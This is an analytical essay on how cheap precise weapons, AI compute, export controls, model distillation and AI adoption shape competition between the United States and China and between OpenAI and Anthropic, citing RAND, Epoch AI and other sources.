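Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. He and Joshua Schwartz argue that armed forces no longer have to choose between numbers and accuracy. In the Second World War, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their target. The United States later developed precise weapons, but bought fewer of them because they were so expensive, and for decades almost no other country could match them. Commercial manufacturing, satellites and AI have since made precise weapons accessible to Iran and the Houthis in Yemen.

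Horowitz and Schwartz write that Iran's Shahed attack drones are worth using even if only 10 or 20% get through. If each drone costs $50,000 and 15% get through, each hit costs the attacker about $330,000. A defender who shot down the rest with one $1 million missile each would spend about $5.7 million per hit. This comparison leaves out the damage the defender prevents, and cheaper interceptors would change it greatly.

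The United States is now buying such weapons as well. Horowitz (2026), in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, reports that the war with Iran has used up several years' worth of Tomahawk missiles, which take a long time to replace. He describes three kinds of cheaper system:

| System | Cost | Progress by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LUCAS attack drone, copied from the Shahed | Similar to a Shahed | In use against Iran |
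| Low-cost cruise missile | About $360,000 each, if the Navy buys 4,500 for $1.6 billion by 2031 | Navy has requested $156 million for the first 353 |
| Medium autonomous warship | About $25 million for the test vessel, without weapons or mission systems | $2.1 billion available for purchases |

The requested 353 missiles would cost about $440,000 each, so the lower price depends on later savings. Even at $440,000, the Navy could buy four for $2 million, the upper figure that Horowitz and Schwartz give for one existing type of air-launched missile. Factories and shipyards limit how fast the United States can build these systems, and more data-centre chips would help little. Horowitz favours autonomous warships partly because yacht builders could make them while the large shipyards are full. He accepts that the Navy has not yet shown that they work reliably under jamming and cyberattack.

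### The case for fewer, better systems

In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, Justin Bronk argues that European armies would be wrong to copy Ukraine's reliance on drones. Russia has spent years learning to stop drones with jammers, nets, armour and guns. Only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launches reach their targets, and fewer still do decisive damage. Bronk accepts that drones cause most Russian losses, but he thinks they succeed partly because minefields, artillery and missiles force Russian troops to spread out. Without those weapons, Russia would find the drones much easier to counter.

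He also points out that Ukraine was slowly losing ground in 2025 despite building millions of drones and using them very skilfully. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Russia had a larger army and many drones of its own, and Ukraine might have lost far more ground without its drones. Ukraine's position may also have improved since. In Teslova's report of May 2026, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War says drones helped push Russian supply lines further from the front. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) objects more broadly that Western countries put too much faith in unmanned systems and underestimate how many people a major war would still require.

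Bronk's alternative is air power. An air force must first destroy or suppress the enemy's air defences, because its bombs are useless, however many it has, if aircraft can't reach their targets safely. After that, a guided bomb costing $20,000 to $30,000 can destroy an armoured vehicle or a command post, and one jet can drop several on each flight. An expensive aircraft therefore lets an air force use cheap weapons.

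CSIS's *Why the Golden Fleet Will Sail* makes a similar argument about ships, noting that larger ones can sometimes launch missiles more cheaply per salvo. Horowitz's figures suggest that small ships are cheaper if only the hulls are counted. Twelve vessels like the Navy's $25 million test ship could carry 96 missiles, as many as the latest version of its main destroyer, for about $300 million. But that price leaves out the weapons and mission systems. Horowitz also wants to link the small ships to larger ones through the Navy's existing combat system. If the enemy sank the larger ships or jammed the links, the small ones might be unable to find targets for their missiles.

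Bronk also wants cheap drones, mainly to exhaust air defences so that better missiles can get through, as Ukraine has done in attacks on Russian S-400 systems. Horowitz and Schwartz recommend much the same combination, along with submarines and stealthy aircraft that survive because the enemy can't find them. They disagree with Bronk mostly about what to build first, perhaps because they have different wars in mind. Horowitz is writing about a naval war with China, for which American shipyards can't build enough large ships in time, while Bronk is writing about a land war with Russia, which has had more practice against drones than anyone except Ukraine.

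## Competition between countries and between companies

A war may end before either side can replace its ships or aircraft. Economic competition lasts longer, so a side can spend its gains on more chips and better models. A small advantage may then grow into a large one, or it may fade as the rival catches up.

### AI workers and national income

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled this process for RAND with two economies, a leader and a follower. Each produces goods from capital and from labour, which includes both people and AI workers. The gap in income per person is:

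Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Each Δ is the leader's value minus the follower's, measured in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. κ is capital per person, x is technology quality, z is AI deployment, and α is capital's share of income, which is 0.3. Technology quality is how much a unit of human or AI labour produces, so it is broader than the quality of one model.

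Extra copies of a model enter through the deployment term:

z = ln(1 + ηa)

Here *a* is the number of AI workers per person, and η is how much work one AI worker does compared with one person. In the table, η is 1 and one side has ten times as many AI workers per person as the other. The last column assumes both sides have the same capital and technology.

| AI workers per person, larger side | AI workers per person, smaller side | Ratio of effective labour | Ratio of income |
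|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 | 4.7 |

In the first row, people still do most of the work on both sides, so having ten times as many AI workers gives the larger side only 9% more effective labour. The smaller side could make up for this with technology that is 9% better. In the third row, its technology would have to be 5.5 times as good. Heim may be right to infer the number of virtual employees from the number of chips, but a tenfold lead in AI workers comes close to a tenfold lead in labour only when AI workers greatly outnumber people.

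Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in late 2025 was the equivalent of 7 million workers, or about 0.04 per member of the American workforce. If each AI worker did as much as one person (η = 1), a rival with a tenth as many would have been less than 4% behind in effective labour. With a higher η, the same advantage requires fewer AI workers. Sytsma allows η to be as high as 16, on the grounds that an AI can work about four times as many hours as a person and might be up to four times as efficient. At 16, the ratio in the first row rises from 1.09 to 2.2.

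Investment can widen the income gap further. If capital costs the same in both economies and investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the leader builds up more capital until the income ratio equals the ratio of effective labour. In the third row, the income ratio would then be 5.5 instead of 3.3.

All this assumes that an AI worker can replace a person in any job. Suppose a construction company gets ten times as many AI designers but no more builders. It will finish few extra houses, but in the model each designer can also lay bricks. The model also assumes that more copies can always make up for lower quality, so it leaves out tasks that weak copies can never do. Sytsma shows in an appendix that a lead can still compound when AI replaces people less perfectly, but he assumes throughout that companies can deploy AI reliably.

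### When hardware binds and when leads compound

In this model, more chips raise output only if hardware is the limiting factor, which happens when the leader's advantage in the AI labour it wants to use exceeds its advantage in hardware. Suppose companies in the leading economy want to use five times as much AI labour as companies in the other economy, but their chips support only three times as much. Their actual advantage is then threefold until they get more chips. If their chips could support ten times as much, extra chips would add nothing until the companies found more uses for AI.

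A lead compounds when the forces that widen it are stronger than those that let the follower catch up. Sytsma describes three ways this can happen. In an "intelligence explosion", better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap grows by itself. In a "development flywheel", what companies learn from using AI improves the technology and encourages more use. With a "hardware moat", the leader spends its extra income on chips, uses them to deploy more AI, and learns from that.

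For the hardware moat, the condition is:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Here β is how much deployment improves technology, and μ is how strongly extra income raises investment in hardware. The technology and hardware gaps change by themselves at rates λx and λh, which are negative when the gaps shrink. Suppose the technology gap would halve in five years (λx = −0.14) and the hardware gap in three and a half (λh = −0.2). If μ is 0.05, the lead compounds when β is above 0.42. If μ is 0.01, β would have to be above 2.66, but Sytsma's simulations use values no higher than 1. A lead in chips can therefore fade even if the leader learns a lot from using them, unless it also invests heavily in more chips.

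An online summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In 40 to 60% of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. An intelligence explosion played a part in 96% of those cases. Only 82 simulations reached that outcome without one, nearly all through the hardware moat.

These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Sytsma let λx vary from −0.30 to 0.50, and the technology gap reinforces itself whenever λx is positive. If he drew values evenly from that range, about 62% of the simulations began with a self-reinforcing gap. The share that ended in dominance is therefore weak evidence of how likely dominance is. The model covers income but leaves out military power, alliances and other countries.

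### American and Chinese compute

The United States has received about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data, shows the American share rising from 60–63% a year in 2022–24 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips, but its chips were less powerful on average.

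Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and chips in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, although the figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, put the compute available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented from foreign clouds. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented.

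China's own factories can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the main obstacle is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. This gap in compute matters more for training models than for running copies of them.

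Qian argues that China's plentiful electricity can't replace the chips it lacks. The country generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though industry uses almost two-thirds of it.

H100-equivalents are an imperfect guide to how many copies of a model a country can run. They compare chips by peak operations per second, but running a model also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions against relying on peak operations per second alone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country with seven times as many H100-equivalents as another could therefore run noticeably more or fewer than seven times as many copies, even if both ran the same model.

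### Export controls and chip sales

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, acted against this in November. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s. That many chips could run about 7,500 copies of a large model, at the earlier example's ten copies per chip. The rule also requires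 licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

If the rule removed all the rented chips that the Institute for Progress expected for 2027, China's total would fall from 8.8 million H100-equivalents to 6 million. The real effect will probably be smaller, because small rentals remain legal, BIS can grant licences and some companies will evade the rule.

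Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared two possible American policies. Under the first, the US lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. Under the second, it enforces limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The table shows the projected ratio of US compute to the compute Chinese companies could use under each policy.

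| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Critics of strict controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to build its own industry faster. If strict controls made China's industry grow fast and looser ones would have made it grow slowly, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold either way, but strict controls would give the US a larger lead before then. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between strict and loose controls is most likely.

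How much these differences affect income depends on how widely each country uses AI. Take two countries with equal populations that turn compute into AI workers at the same rate. If the leader has 0.1 AI workers per person and η is 1, raising its advantage from threefold to seventeenfold increases its lead in effective labour only from 6% to 9%. If it has ten AI workers per person, the same change raises its effective labour from 2.5 to 6.9 times the follower's.

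Chip sales could change the balance quickly. Since January 2026 the US has considered applications to sell H200s to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling 3 million of them in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so the sale would raise the Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026 by about 65%. Beijing might not allow purchases on that scale. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips.

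Export controls are only part of the reason China has less compute than the United States. Chinese companies also spend less, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that five large American companies would spend $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for China's major companies.

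### Buying model quality with compute

Compute and model quality are partly the same advantage, because developers use compute to improve their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) argues that a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably can't keep up at the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

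A developer with few chips can try to invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or train on the outputs of its rivals' models. Epoch AI doubts that having less compute helps developers invent better methods. A chip shortage may encourage researchers to look for ways to use less compute, as it did at DeepSeek, but they need chips to test whether an idea works at scale. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

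Copying the leader's methods helps more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several rivals produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute to train R1 as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But a developer who learns a method on the day of release may need three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders also copy methods from smaller rivals, especially those that publish their work.

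Distillation is the strongest objection to the argument from compute, because a developer that trains on a better model's answers gets some of the benefit of the leader's spending. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens.

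Small models can learn only part of what a large one can do. R1, with 37 billion active parameters, scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Developers also improve reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes a lot of compute, and copying a rival's answers can't fully replace it. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

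Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress used model scores to calculate that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation and about 6.5 months with it. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the lead, 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold advantage. Distillation would then help the trailing side about as much as quadrupling its training compute, which fits Epoch AI's guess.

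The remaining gap between American and Chinese models looks small when people compare answers to everyday questions. On Arena, where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026, which means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI notes that people also preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does much worse on some other tests. Two models can therefore be almost equally popular but differ greatly on hard tasks. A joint American and British assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the newest American models in cybersecurity.

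The best open-weight models have also trailed the frontier by a fairly constant margin, largely because many of them come from the same Chinese developers. A side that depends on these models can run many copies, but the copies will be months behind the frontier, and the side needs developers to keep publishing their weights. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of becoming less open.

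Distillation may become harder too. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that in November the US government and American developers moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. A leader can also keep its best model from the public, but then it earns less from that model.

Running more copies to do AI research could eventually widen the gap in quality. AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case with a thousand times as much research talent, in which every AI researcher matched the best people in the field. Progress became only 25 times as fast, because the researchers had to share the same chips for their experiments. In the earlier formula for parallel research, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.47. This forecast rests on assumptions, but it shows why a company with many copies may still want more chips for experiments.

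### Chinese models in use

If the number of copies decided the competition, the country with more chips should serve more tokens and earn more from them. The evidence on tokens is mixed. Chinese models are often among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from many companies. Epoch AI warns that this is misleading because most Claude users, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so companies outside China can run them on their own chips. The model's developer then gains users without supplying any compute.

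The United States leads more clearly in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices explain part of this gap, so the gap in use may be smaller. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost a seventh to an eighth as much per output token as GPT-5.5. If all Chinese tokens were that much cheaper, the six companies could have earned a tenth as much as the two American companies while selling about three-quarters as many tokens. This is only an illustration, since the six also earn money from advertising, licences and work for businesses and governments.

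People in the Chinese industry describe compute as a serious limit. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening. According to Qian, the shortage also makes it harder for Chinese developers to recruit researchers from the United States, who would have fewer chips there for testing new ideas. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

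### OpenAI and Anthropic

Comparing two American companies removes many of the differences between countries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly 1.5 times Anthropic's 1.19 million. The ranges are wide, at 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 0.84 to 1.72 million for Anthropic, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind in compute.

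Anthropic's models were at least as good by some measures. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena rankings in March 2026, and Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Anthropic may also have earned more than OpenAI in the summer of 2026, although the figures are unaudited. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In mid-August, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times) put OpenAI's at over $40 billion. If the companies' shares of compute had stayed the same since December, Anthropic would have earned more than twice as much per chip as OpenAI.

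The order may have changed soon afterwards. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, published *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. A rise from just over $40 billion in about six weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may have used different definitions of revenue. The compute figures are also more than six months older than the revenue figures, and both companies were growing quickly.

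The comparison still suggests that a company can compete with fewer copies of its model if customers will pay more for each copy's work. Many people use OpenAI's ChatGPT for free, so some of the company's chips produce tokens that earn little. But both OpenAI and Anthropic act as if they need more chips, whichever has the better model. Despite the strength of its models, Anthropic reportedly held back Mythos for lack of capacity, and it has since rented chips from SpaceX, which develops rival models. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

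### The case that adoption decides

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks both chips and the best models get too much attention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through the whole economy. This takes decades and requires many people with ordinary engineering skills. In one of his examples, from the late nineteenth century, Germany had better chemists, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and new production methods across industries.

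On this view, a country with slightly worse AI and fewer chips than a rival could gain more from AI if its factories, hospitals and offices learned to use it sooner. China's emphasis on efficient models and practical uses would then be a strength. *Decisive Economic Advantage* likewise suggests that China's ability to build and deploy at scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on frontier models.

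Ding himself has argued that China spreads new technology less well than its research record suggests. Official emphasis on adoption also doesn't show that companies have found profitable uses. Successful adoption also needs more compute, because every office that starts using agents adds to the demand for tokens. In Sytsma's terms, adoption matters most while there is spare hardware, and chips matter more once companies want more AI labour than they can run. China could reach that point sooner because it has fewer chips.

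Even companies that adopt AI quickly may not get much more finished work from it. In software development, where adoption has been unusually fast, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Amdahl's law is one possible explanation. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast without speeding up the rest. A team would then produce 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could produce only 56% more, because people would still have to decide what to build, check that it worked and prepare it for users. A better model might take over some of those jobs too. Extra copies that only write code wouldn't do those jobs or bring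 the software more users.
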